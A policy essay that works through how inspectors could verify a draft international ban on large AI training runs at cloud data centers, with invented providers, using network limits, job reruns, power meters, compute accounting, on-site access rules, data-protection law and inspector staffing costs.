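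Inspectors could also restrict the network to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe "pods" of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and only one megabit a second between pods. Ordinary data-center links can carry 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors could check the cables and switches with cameras and occasional visits, without needing to see any code.

Scher and Thiergart derived the limit from the traffic figures for Llama. They allowed for better training methods that exchange a hundredth as much data each time, and do so a hundredth as often, which would reduce the traffic from 131 gigabytes a second to about 13 megabytes. They then set the limit about a hundred times lower, at 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second. This would make training across pods roughly a hundred times slower but leave enough capacity for text.

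The limit would also interfere with legitimate work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so operators would need a switch that opens the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that generate images or video might not work at all. Better methods of training over slow links could force inspectors to tighten the limit.

The bigger difficulty is that Scher and Thiergart designed these pods to stop runs on thousands of chips, while the later draft agreement prohibits much smaller runs. At 50% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, a single pod of 128 H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 22 hours and the Strict Threshold in about three months, without sending any data outside the pod.

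Pods of 16 would fit the draft better. Each would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, the same as the largest private cluster the draft allows without monitoring. Meta has run Llama 3.1 405B on 16 chips, so a pod that small can still serve a large model, though probably less efficiently than a bigger one. Tarnmoor could put 448 of Velden's chips into 28 such pods for the chatbot and leave fast links among the 64 that Velden needs for fine-tuning, so that inspectors could concentrate on those 64.

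### Rerunning jobs and accounting for the hours

The most direct check on a declared training job is to rerun part of it. The developer regularly saves the partly trained model, along with the data, settings and random numbers used. Inspectors pick a few stretches of training between saves, rerun them in a data center that both sides trust, and compare each result with the next saved model. This takes far less computing than the whole job and can confirm almost anything about it, including the size of the model and the training data.

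Rerunning is harder for a chatbot, because inspectors would need its users' prompts. Rerunning also shows only that the declared work took place, not whether the chips did anything else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in measurements on A100 chips that power readings can help inspectors check for undeclared work.

Power alone is a poor measure of the amount of computation, because the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. In the worst case, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for 16-bit arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because chips process shorter numbers faster. Rerunning the declared work under matching conditions, along with other restrictions, reduced the figure to 5.9% in the most favorable case.

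Velden's 512 chips could perform at most 1.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days with 16-bit numbers. If H100s behave like A100s, up to 1.5 × 10^24 operations could go undetected with a power meter alone, enough for a prohibited run. The reruns and other restrictions reduce the undetected amount to about 8 × 10^22 operations, far below the Strict Threshold but above the Monitored one.

Inspectors can combine all these methods in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. They add up the chip-hours they have verified and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a violation. Velden's rental totals 368,640 chip-hours. A prohibited run would take at least 140,000, even at full utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, so inspectors can rule one out on those chips by accounting for 62% of the hours. To rule out an unapproved run above the Monitored Threshold, they would have to account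 for 99.6%.

Measurements are therefore much better suited to enforcing the Strict Threshold than the Monitored one. Even the 62% requires care, because a customer can honestly declare less computation than the chips performed. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that took 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors should count the repeated operations, or they will overestimate the customer's spare hours.

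### Switching off what nobody can verify

If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the draft agreement's fallback is to power off the chips. The Coalition Technical Body could try milder restrictions first. Scher and colleagues would let it limit the links between chips, cap the chips' speed, or restrict the number formats they may use.

It is easy to check that a chip is switched off. An idle A100 still drew at least 63 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, so even a simple meter is enough to distinguish idle chips from chips without power. Scher and Thiergart rate unplugging a data center as highly feasible within a year, which makes it one of the few measures regulators could rely on from the start of a ban.

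Switching off Velden's 512 chips would also cost Tarnmoor about $31,000 a day in lost rent, at $2.50 per chip-hour. The draft doesn't define how much assurance is enough, so Tarnmoor couldn't predict which customers it might lose. Whole-machine rentals with constantly changing jobs would be most at risk, and a managed service running a few known models would be safest. Tarnmoor should wire the AI hall in Frankfurt separately, so that switching off the chips doesn't take its customers' websites and stored files offline.

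## Admitting inspectors while protecting secrets

All of these checks require people inside the building. Someone has to install the power meters, check them for tampering and, in the worst case, watch technicians unplug the chips. The draft agreement would give some of this work to inspectors from rival countries, even though cloud companies bar most of their own employees from these buildings.

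### The access the draft demands

Under Article VII, every state accepts continuous on-site verification of how its declared sites use their chips. The Coalition Technical Body chooses the methods, which may include resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. The American and Chinese inspectors who must sign for each sizable training run would also be on site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Few cloud sites would be too remote to meet that limit.

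Any member state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council decides whether the information behind the request is credible. If the Council finds it credible, the host state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

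The annual limit of 20 would rarely matter, because the United States and China could each use their Council veto to block an inspection of their own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft could fix this by taking away the vote of the country under suspicion. The limit would then stop one power from harassing the other with unlimited requests.

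In twenty-four hours, an operator could delete a training run but could not quietly remove the machines. The 600 H100s that the invented provider Tarnmoor keeps in Singapore fill 75 servers, each weighing well over 100 kilograms, and officials would be searching the trucks. A challenge inspection is therefore much better at finding undeclared chips than at establishing what a chip was computing the day before.

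### How cloud companies control entry now

Amazon's cloud division lets employees into a data center only if they have a business reason. They must request access to a specific part of the building, and the permission expires. An employee must apply on behalf of outside visitors, who are escorted once they arrive. Google says in its security documentation that fewer than 1% of its employees will ever enter one of its data centers.

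Customers almost never visit data centers, because letting each one send an inspector would create a security problem. Instead, an outside auditor goes on behalf of all of them. In the United States, the audit usually produces a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm tests over several months whether the provider's security controls work as described. The firm might check, for example, that the provider took back the badges of people who left the company. Customers can read the report after signing a confidentiality agreement.

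European Union rules that took effect in January 2025 require banks' contracts for critical computing services to give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. Cloud companies therefore have some experience with government examiners.

A treaty inspection would still differ from an accounting firm's audit. The provider chooses and pays the firm, which tests procedures and has little reason to suspect a hidden hall of servers. An auditor might confirm that Tarnmoor logs everyone who enters the building in Frankfurt without asking what its customer Velden was computing there. But Tarnmoor already keeps badge logs, visitor lists and hardware disposal records for its auditors, and these would also be useful to a treaty inspector.

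### What an inspector could learn

An inspector in one of Google's data halls would see how the company connects and cools its own chips. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a Chinese citizen visiting the United States as an export to China, and a close enough look at the equipment can count as a release. Scher and colleagues cite this "deemed export" rule as a tool for keeping dangerous AI research from spreading. Without an exemption or a license, the rule would also apply to the inspectors they propose.

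A model's parameters, or weights, are worth more than a view of the hardware, because anyone who copies them has the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Velden would lose little if its weights were copied, because its chatbot uses a model that anyone can download, but a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a private model would lose a great deal.

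Customers' data has legal protection as well as commercial value. Federal health-privacy law makes a cloud company that stores a hospital's patient records directly responsible for protecting them, and banks pass their duties of secrecy on to suppliers by contract. Amazon and Microsoft also run separate data centers for classified US government work, operated by Americans with security clearances.

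WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, advises checking whether any supplier, employee or investor could give "countries of concern" access to data covered by the Justice Department's Data Security Program. China is one of those countries, and stationing a Chinese inspector at the site would come close to what the program is meant to prevent. The program's rules appear to exempt dealings that an international agreement requires, so a treaty alone might solve the legal problem, but it wouldn't solve the practical problem of protecting the data.

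Most of these secrets, such as the contents of a patient's scan, don't help an inspector determine whether someone is training a prohibited model, but training code and training data do.

### Safeguards at the site and their limits

Under Article IV, supervised access to code and data includes measures against copying and a log of who viewed what. The technical body's staff can review the material at the site, but the inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. The US Senate set a similar condition when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, prohibiting the transfer of chemical samples that inspectors collect in the United States to laboratories abroad.

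These rules protect data better than ideas. Nobody can memorize 140 gigabytes, but a good researcher who reads the code once may remember a new training technique for years. The draft's whitelist of training techniques reduces this risk, perhaps unintentionally, because the code should contain few techniques that inspectors don't already know. A company with a secret technique would have to disclose it to get it onto the list, or do without it. A company's methods for selecting and cleaning its training data would still be valuable secrets.

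The draft requires both sides to approve the inspectors who carry out challenge inspections. It doesn't provide for vetting those who live near a site and visit it every day, though they would learn far more. The same approved list should cover them. Countries could also abuse a right to reject inspectors. In September 2023, Iran used one to bar several of the most experienced inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Limiting the number of rejections would help, as would requiring a replacement to be available before a rejection takes effect.

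Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at sites that are sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues have military and intelligence data centers in mind, and they concede that other countries may find the arrangement unfair. It also creates a loophole, because a government that wanted to train a prohibited model would probably do it in its own secure facility rather than on machines rented from Tarnmoor. Fewer visits to these sites are acceptable only if the monitoring instruments there are better.

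An instrument can protect secrets by reporting a verdict and nothing else. Suppose a power probe takes ten million readings a second, as Gargiulo and Kulp's did, and stores each in two bytes. Its raw output is 20 megabytes a second. If somebody had rigged the equipment to smuggle out a 140-gigabyte model, a channel that wide could carry it in about two hours. Now suppose the instrument reports only "as declared" or "not as declared", every 30 seconds, for each of Velden's 512 chips. Its total output is

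512 × 2,880 ≈ 1.5 million bits a day,

and the same theft would take more than 2,000 years. An encryption key is a different matter, since a typical one has only 256 bits, and a rigged instrument could send that in its first report. Reducing the output to one verdict a day for the whole rental would stretch the theft of a key to more than eight months, by which time Tarnmoor should have changed it.

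Both sides have to trust such an instrument, however accurate its sensors are. Tarnmoor needs to know that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it to approve everything. American, Russian and IAEA engineers faced this problem in the late 1990s, when they designed detectors for plutonium from dismantled warheads that would show only a red or a green light. One remedy is to build several identical instruments, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and install one of the rest.

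Scher and Thiergart describe a version that would sit next to the AI chip: a secure processor that compares a snapshot of the chip's memory with the declared job, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. (A provider that had paid $31,000 for each chip would want to hear about false alarms first.)

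### A duty of confidence and a rule to share everything

Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. Challenge inspectors must take "absolute care" of sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent. A later paragraph requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering or withholding anything.

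The effect is clearest with model weights. Suppose an American company wants to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune a private model that it trained before the ban. This is legal with approval. But Article IV lets the technical body request copies of the model during and after training, and Article X then requires the body to share what it receives. On a literal reading of the draft, the Chinese government could get one of the best American models even if no inspector removed anything from the data center.

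Scher and colleagues include the sharing rule because they expect neither power to rely on an international body's summary of the evidence, so each must be able to do its own analysis. If the technical body could withhold information, the country that received less would suspect it of covering up a violation. A German company might reasonably ask why its secrets should go to two foreign governments while its own government has no such right to theirs. The draft justifies this only on the grounds that those two governments matter most.

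The conflict is easier to resolve before sensitive information reaches the technical body. Scher and colleagues recommend in their commentary that the body avoid collecting such information whenever possible, and the treaty text should follow that advice. Code, training data and model weights could stay in a locked room at the site, on machines with no network connection. American and Chinese inspectors could run the same tests there, and only the results would leave the room. The technical body would not hold the weights, so it could share everything it had.

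### Working rules from other inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects the secrets of drug and chemical companies during inspections through a procedure called managed access. A country that receives a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also let the inspectors enter only some buildings, which they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

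The rules would transfer well to Tarnmoor's building in Frankfurt. Suppose inspectors suspect that some of its 200 racks of ordinary servers contain AI chips. Tarnmoor could cover any labels that show customers' names, switch off the screens and let the inspectors pick 40 racks to open. Without reading any files, the inspectors would have about a 90% chance of opening at least one rack with undeclared AI servers if ten of the 200 held them.

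Managed access is slower under the convention, which lets a country keep inspectors out of the area they asked to enter for up to 108 hours after they arrive, more than four times as long as the draft allows. Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute, because no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect.

American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). To avoid a repeat, the paper suggests inspecting only the largest AI clusters, perhaps just by checking randomly chosen racks for signs that someone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. A ban that covers clusters of 17 chips can't limit inspections to the largest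 sites, but inspectors could still check randomly chosen racks at every site.

The IAEA depends on equipment between visits. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals for monitoring over 700 nuclear facilities. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a cabinet but doesn't prevent it. Sealing each of the 15,000 servers on Tarnmoor's American campus would take nearly two-thirds as many seals as the IAEA uses worldwide, and technicians would break several a day just to replace failed chips. It would be more practical to seal the network cabinets and point cameras at the doors of the AI halls, as long as no screen was legible in the footage.

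IAEA inspectors also check a facility's design, sometimes during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same for data centers, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. These checks cost little for a new building. For an old one, inspectors could compare the plans with the actual walls.

The closest model for daily access is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Federal rules require the plant to give them the same unfettered access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff from warning one another that an inspector is coming. The commission moves residents to a new site after some years to keep them from getting too friendly with the people they inspect.

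American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. The draft's rule on signatures works the same way, so if China recalled its inspectors during a diplomatic dispute, every new training run above 10^22 FLOP, anywhere in the world, would have to wait. Inference could presumably continue under cameras and meters. A deputy inspector from a third country, approved in advance by both powers, would make the system less fragile, though China might not want to give up the leverage.

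### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began voluntarily admitting resident outsiders in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like" access. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the six evaluators can publish their findings without an Anthropic veto. The company supplies their equipment and workspace and can demand some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

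These terms are much better than those evaluators had a few months earlier. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

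OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of assessors in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in detail. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, provides the devices they use on site and decides whether they may see more than the agreement covers. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

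OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to provide access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says this access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

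A treaty could not copy the redaction terms, because inspectors under a ban would have to report compute and training information, which is Anthropic's example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. If Velden could remove its FLOP total from an inspector's findings, the rest would be useless. Redaction also requires the reader to trust the evaluator, and the Chinese government won't trust an American inspector's findings about Google the way Parliament may trust METR's about Anthropic.

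Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a six-person team's four months inside OpenAI, treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its access as essential. An inspector's report under a ban should likewise state what it omits and whether the verdict depends on it. The full version could stay in the locked room at the site, where inspectors from both powers could read it, much as OpenAI's board committee receives the complete findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for cool-off periods. Treaty inspectors would need these too, because companies would be eager to hire someone who had read the training code of three rivals.

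An organization that holds other people's secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May, including one failed attempt to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. The technical body would hold the location and serial number of almost all the world's large AI clusters, so its attackers would include intelligence services.

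### Warrants and closely regulated industries

An inspector in the United States also needs a legal right to enter, and the treaty alone may not provide it. The Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) put the Constitution above treaties, and the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner had turned them away.

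Such a warrant is easier to get than the kind police need. The agency doesn't have to show evidence of a violation, only that it chose the site under a reasonable and neutral plan. A published schedule for visiting every declared site should be enough.

The U.S. Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, on the theory that anyone who chooses to run such a business expects inspections. *New York v. Burger* (1987) set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit when, where and what inspectors search enough to substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to put hotels in this class, noting that it had accepted only four industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards.

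AI data centers would probably not qualify today. Their case would be stronger under a ban, with every covered cluster registered and the government regarding misuse as a threat to human survival. Even so, relying on a statute that works only if the Court adds a fifth industry would be an unnecessary risk. Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of a license to operate a covered cluster, and provide for warrants when an operator refuses anyway.

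The United States already handles chemical weapons inspections in a similar way. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government gets an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, it must get a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. If the same rule applied to the draft agreement and the suspicion came from Chinese intelligence, China would have 24 hours to show an American judge enough of its evidence to justify the search. Congress might prefer a special court with cleared judges, like the one that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance.

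Inspectors with permission to enter Tarnmoor's building would still have to respect its customers' rights. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies that serve the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' files to the government or anyone else. But a customer can consent, so Tarnmoor's contracts should state from the start that inspectors may examine training jobs. Customers who never train anything could sign a narrower clause covering meters and serial numbers.

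### How many inspectors it would take

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after weekends, holidays, illness and training. Keeping one person at a post around the clock therefore takes

8,760 ÷ 1,750 ≈ 5 people.

If the United States and China each fill one post, a site needs ten, and Tarnmoor's three sites need 30. Assume that each inspector costs $200,000 a year, including travel and housing, and that Tarnmoor rents out every chip at $2.50 an hour:

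| Tarnmoor's site | Yearly rent | Ten inspectors ($2 million) as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| US campus, 120,000 chips | $2.6 billion | 0.08% |
| Frankfurt, 6,000 chips | $131 million | 1.5% |
| Singapore, 600 chips | $13 million | 15% |

The last row gives a better reason to move small clusters into big sites than any security argument does. A cluster of 24 chips would bring in only about $526,000 a year, roughly a quarter of what its inspectors cost.

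The American campus would need more than the minimum number of inspectors because they would also have to review code there. At a rough estimate, two new training runs would start each day. If each run takes one inspector from each country two working days to review, the reviews alone would occupy about seven people per country. That brings the campus to 24 and Tarnmoor's total to 44.

A worldwide system would be large by arms control standards. If the ban had 700 declared sites, as many as the nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors, guarding them all around the clock would take 7,000 people and cost $1.4 billion a year. That is nearly three times the IAEA's staff of about 2,500. Under the draft, the United States and China would at first pay the technical body's regular budget.

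*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but warns that it is labor-intensive and can't by itself provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and meters can do most of the monitoring instead. Article VII requires continuous verification but leaves open whether a person or a machine does it, so a site such as Tarnmoor's hall in Singapore could have seals, cameras and a few unannounced visits a month. Recruiting inspectors may be harder than paying them, because few people can read training code well, and many of those who can were earning far more than $200,000 at the companies the ban would restrict.

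### The objection to Chinese inspectors

Many American officials would probably refuse to have Chinese inspectors in these data centers on any terms. WilmerHale relays warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already inside the networks of American infrastructure, ready to disrupt it in a crisis. A resident inspector would easily learn what those hackers are trying to find out, such as which controllers run the cooling and where the power comes in. This knowledge would also be useful for a military attack on a data center, like the drone strikes that hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

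The draft does little to separate inspectors from spies. Article X has the United States and China each build its verification effort on its existing intelligence services. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. China would have as much reason to worry about American inspectors as the United States would about Chinese ones.

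Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. They also think that neither the United States nor China would accept an agreement it could not verify for itself, so the United States could not send inspectors to Inner Mongolia if it kept Chinese inspectors out of Ohio. The history of arms control partly supports this view. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the START I treaty led to hundreds of inspections within a few years.

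Those inspectors mostly counted missiles, which revealed little about how to build one. An inspector who reads training code may learn how to train a better model with fewer FLOP. The harm would extend beyond the company that owned the code, because every improvement in training methods shortens the time a violator needs to build a prohibited model. The comparison with a race to superintelligence doesn't fully resolve this concern, since the leak makes such a race easier to restart. This risk is a good reason to keep the list of approved techniques short and conservative.

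The threat to the buildings is easier to reduce. Chinese inspectors need to see the AI halls, their meters and the code for approved runs, but not the cooling controls or the guards' schedule. Inspectors from a third country could search the rest of the site for hidden servers.

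## Data centers on foreign soil

Inspectors can enter a data center only if the government that controls the territory lets them in. The draft agreement makes each state responsible for the AI chips within its jurisdiction, which most naturally means that the host state declares the site, whatever the provider's nationality. If Tarnmoor, the invented provider, had its headquarters in the United States, Germany would still declare Tarnmoor's 6,000 chips in Frankfurt, and Singapore would declare the 600 in the hall Tarnmoor rents there.

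"Jurisdiction" can also be based on ownership, though. Washington has authority over American companies wherever they operate, and it could claim that the Frankfurt chips are its own to declare. The treaty text should settle this in favor of territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) describes territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and one that small states have as well as large ones. A law aimed at machines in another country is harder to enforce, and the other country may contest it.

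Some host states already have a partial register of data centers. Norway requires data-center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. European Union rules require any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report its energy use every year. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so that threshold is equivalent to about 390 chips. Tarnmoor's Frankfurt building is far above it, but a cluster of 100 H100s in a small building could go unreported.

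### Where the rentable chips are

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the cloud regions run by six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centers where a customer can choose to run its jobs. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent Nvidia GPUs in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together almost half.

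| Group in the census | Countries | Chips for rent in October 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17 | A100 or H100, suited to training | United States, China, Germany, Singapore |
| Compute South | 13 | Only the V100 of 2017, better suited to inference | Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | United Arab Emirates, Norway, Poland |

The census counts regions rather than chips, and it leaves out neoclouds and Google's own chips. It is also old, and Epoch AI's estimated growth rate implies that the world's AI computing capacity has grown roughly fortyfold since then. Malaysia had one region with V100s in 2023 and now has two large AI data centers in Johor alone. China led in regions but never in computing power, and most of the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracked in December 2026 are in the United States.

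Countries in the Compute South would still have sites to declare, because the draft's limit applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and 41 of the larger V100s have more.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, including three from hyperscalers, about why the best chips were so concentrated. One explanation was that developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to American regions with little loss of performance. But inference for a product like a voice assistant works better when the server is near the user. Under a ban, many host states would therefore mostly supervise inference, and much of the training that needs approval would be for foreign customers.

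### Four cross-border cases

| Case | Who registers the chips | Who admits inspectors | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider in a member state | Host state | Host state | Provider, on the host's order or Washington's |
| American provider in a state outside the ban | Nobody under the agreement, though Washington could demand a list | Host state, if it wants to | Provider, unless the host seizes the site |
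| Chinese provider in a member state | Host state | Host state | Provider, on the host's order or Beijing's |
| Customer renting across a border | State where the chips are | State where the chips are | Provider, on the host's order |

Tarnmoor's Frankfurt data center is the first and easiest case. German law would require Tarnmoor to report its chips and admit inspectors, and Tarnmoor could suspend a customer's account from Frankfurt or from its head office.

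A provider can face conflicting demands from several governments at once. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union put Nayara under sanctions. India had no such sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Under a ban, Germany might want to stop a job that the United States wanted to continue. The agreement should allow either government to order a stop, and should not allow either to forbid one.

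Suppose Tarnmoor also had a site in a country that refused to join. The draft's duties would not bind that country, and inspectors would need visas to enter. The US government could order Tarnmoor to list its chips there and stop serving customers, and Tarnmoor could lock its software remotely. But if the host government took control of the building, its engineers could wipe the servers and install other software. When sanctions forced Western leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines in 2022, more than 400 of the leased aircraft were in Russia, and most stayed there. Providers should bring their chips home before the ban takes effect, while the host country still has an incentive to stay on good terms.

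A Chinese provider in a member state has the same duties as Tarnmoor, so Singapore would declare an Alibaba hall like any other. The provider's chips may be harder to account for. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS reaffirmed a license requirement dating from November 2023. The requirement applies to anyone shipping advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the company's data center is in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese provider that has newer American chips in one of those places without a license therefore probably has a reason to conceal them.

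To check, Singapore would need sales records from the country where the chips' designer or the server maker is based. Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the unexplained gap in its chip records. But Singapore has had trouble getting this kind of help. According to Garekar, its home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case of Super Micro, an American server supplier. A ban would make Singapore responsible for every chip on its territory, so it should also give Singapore a right to those sales records.

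The fourth case is Velden, the invented company from Shenzhen that rents 512 chips in Frankfurt. The chips are in Germany, the provider's head office is in the United States, and the engineers are in China. Somebody must tell the Coalition Technical Body about Velden's fine-tuning run before it starts, and Germany and China could each assume that the other had done so. Germany should do it, since the inspectors who approve the run have to be at the site.

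If Velden trained something prohibited, Germany could have Tarnmoor cut it off, but only China could arrest anyone in Shenzhen. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team on countries that stay outside the ban describes the draft's "do-not-assist" duties, which make it unlawful for a member's citizens and companies to fund, host or otherwise enable banned research anywhere in the world.

### Conflicting laws on data

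Asking for a customer's files raises several legal conflicts between countries that counting chips and measuring power mostly avoid. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Congress passed the Act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland.

EU law, however, restricts handing data to foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an order from a foreign court or authority to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company that complies without one needs some other legal ground for the transfer. The EU's Data Act has applied similar limits to non-personal data held by cloud companies since September 2025. If the FBI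 served Tarnmoor with a warrant for Velden's files in Frankfurt, Tarnmoor might break German law by handing them over or US law by refusing.

The ban would avoid most of this conflict if the host state demanded the records. Germany, for example, would be requesting records on its own soil under its own law, and the agreement would be the kind of treaty that EU law requires. The CLOUD Act would be a poor substitute anyway, because it lets criminal investigators obtain stored files but gives nobody the right to enter a building or clamp a probe around a cable.

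The draft's rule that the technical body must pass everything on to Washington and Beijing is a bigger problem in Europe, because a treaty doesn't override fundamental rights there. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that the EU could not conclude an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data as written. In 2015 and 2020 the court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. It would probably also reject an arrangement that sent the same kind of data unfiltered to the Chinese government as well.

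Serial numbers and FLOP totals don't identify anyone, so Germany could share them freely. It could keep the home addresses and identity numbers of Velden's owners in a national registry, give the technical body a code for each customer, and disclose the customer's name only in an investigation. Velden's training data, which may contain personal details of people outside the company, could stay on machines at the site.

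China's Data Security Law similarly forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. If Velden keeps its training code in Shenzhen, Beijing would need to grant standing approval for submissions under the agreement.

### Sovereign clouds

In June 2025 a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. It asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

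Providers have responded to this worry with "sovereign clouds", which they say give customers more protection from foreign governments. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and it is separate from Amazon's other regions. But Amazon still owns it, so an American court might decide that Amazon controls the data.

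In a stricter arrangement, a European company runs an American company's cloud software. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud in France. The French defense company Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's. France's most demanding security certificate for clouds limits non-European ownership of a provider to 24% per shareholder and 39% in total.

A site run by Bleu would suit the host-state rule well because France clearly has authority over it. But Washington could no longer order the operator to shut it down, which would matter if France ignored a violation. Sovereign clouds also often let customers hold their own encryption keys, so the operator may be unable to read a file even when a French court orders it to. Inspectors would then have to rely on power meters or on customers who agree to open their files.

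The draft allows foreigners less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security, so governments might also claim that status for a sovereign cloud. A cloud that mostly handles tax returns and school records shouldn't qualify. The exemption would be easier to contain if it applied only to the data halls used for military or intelligence work.

### Licenses in Singapore

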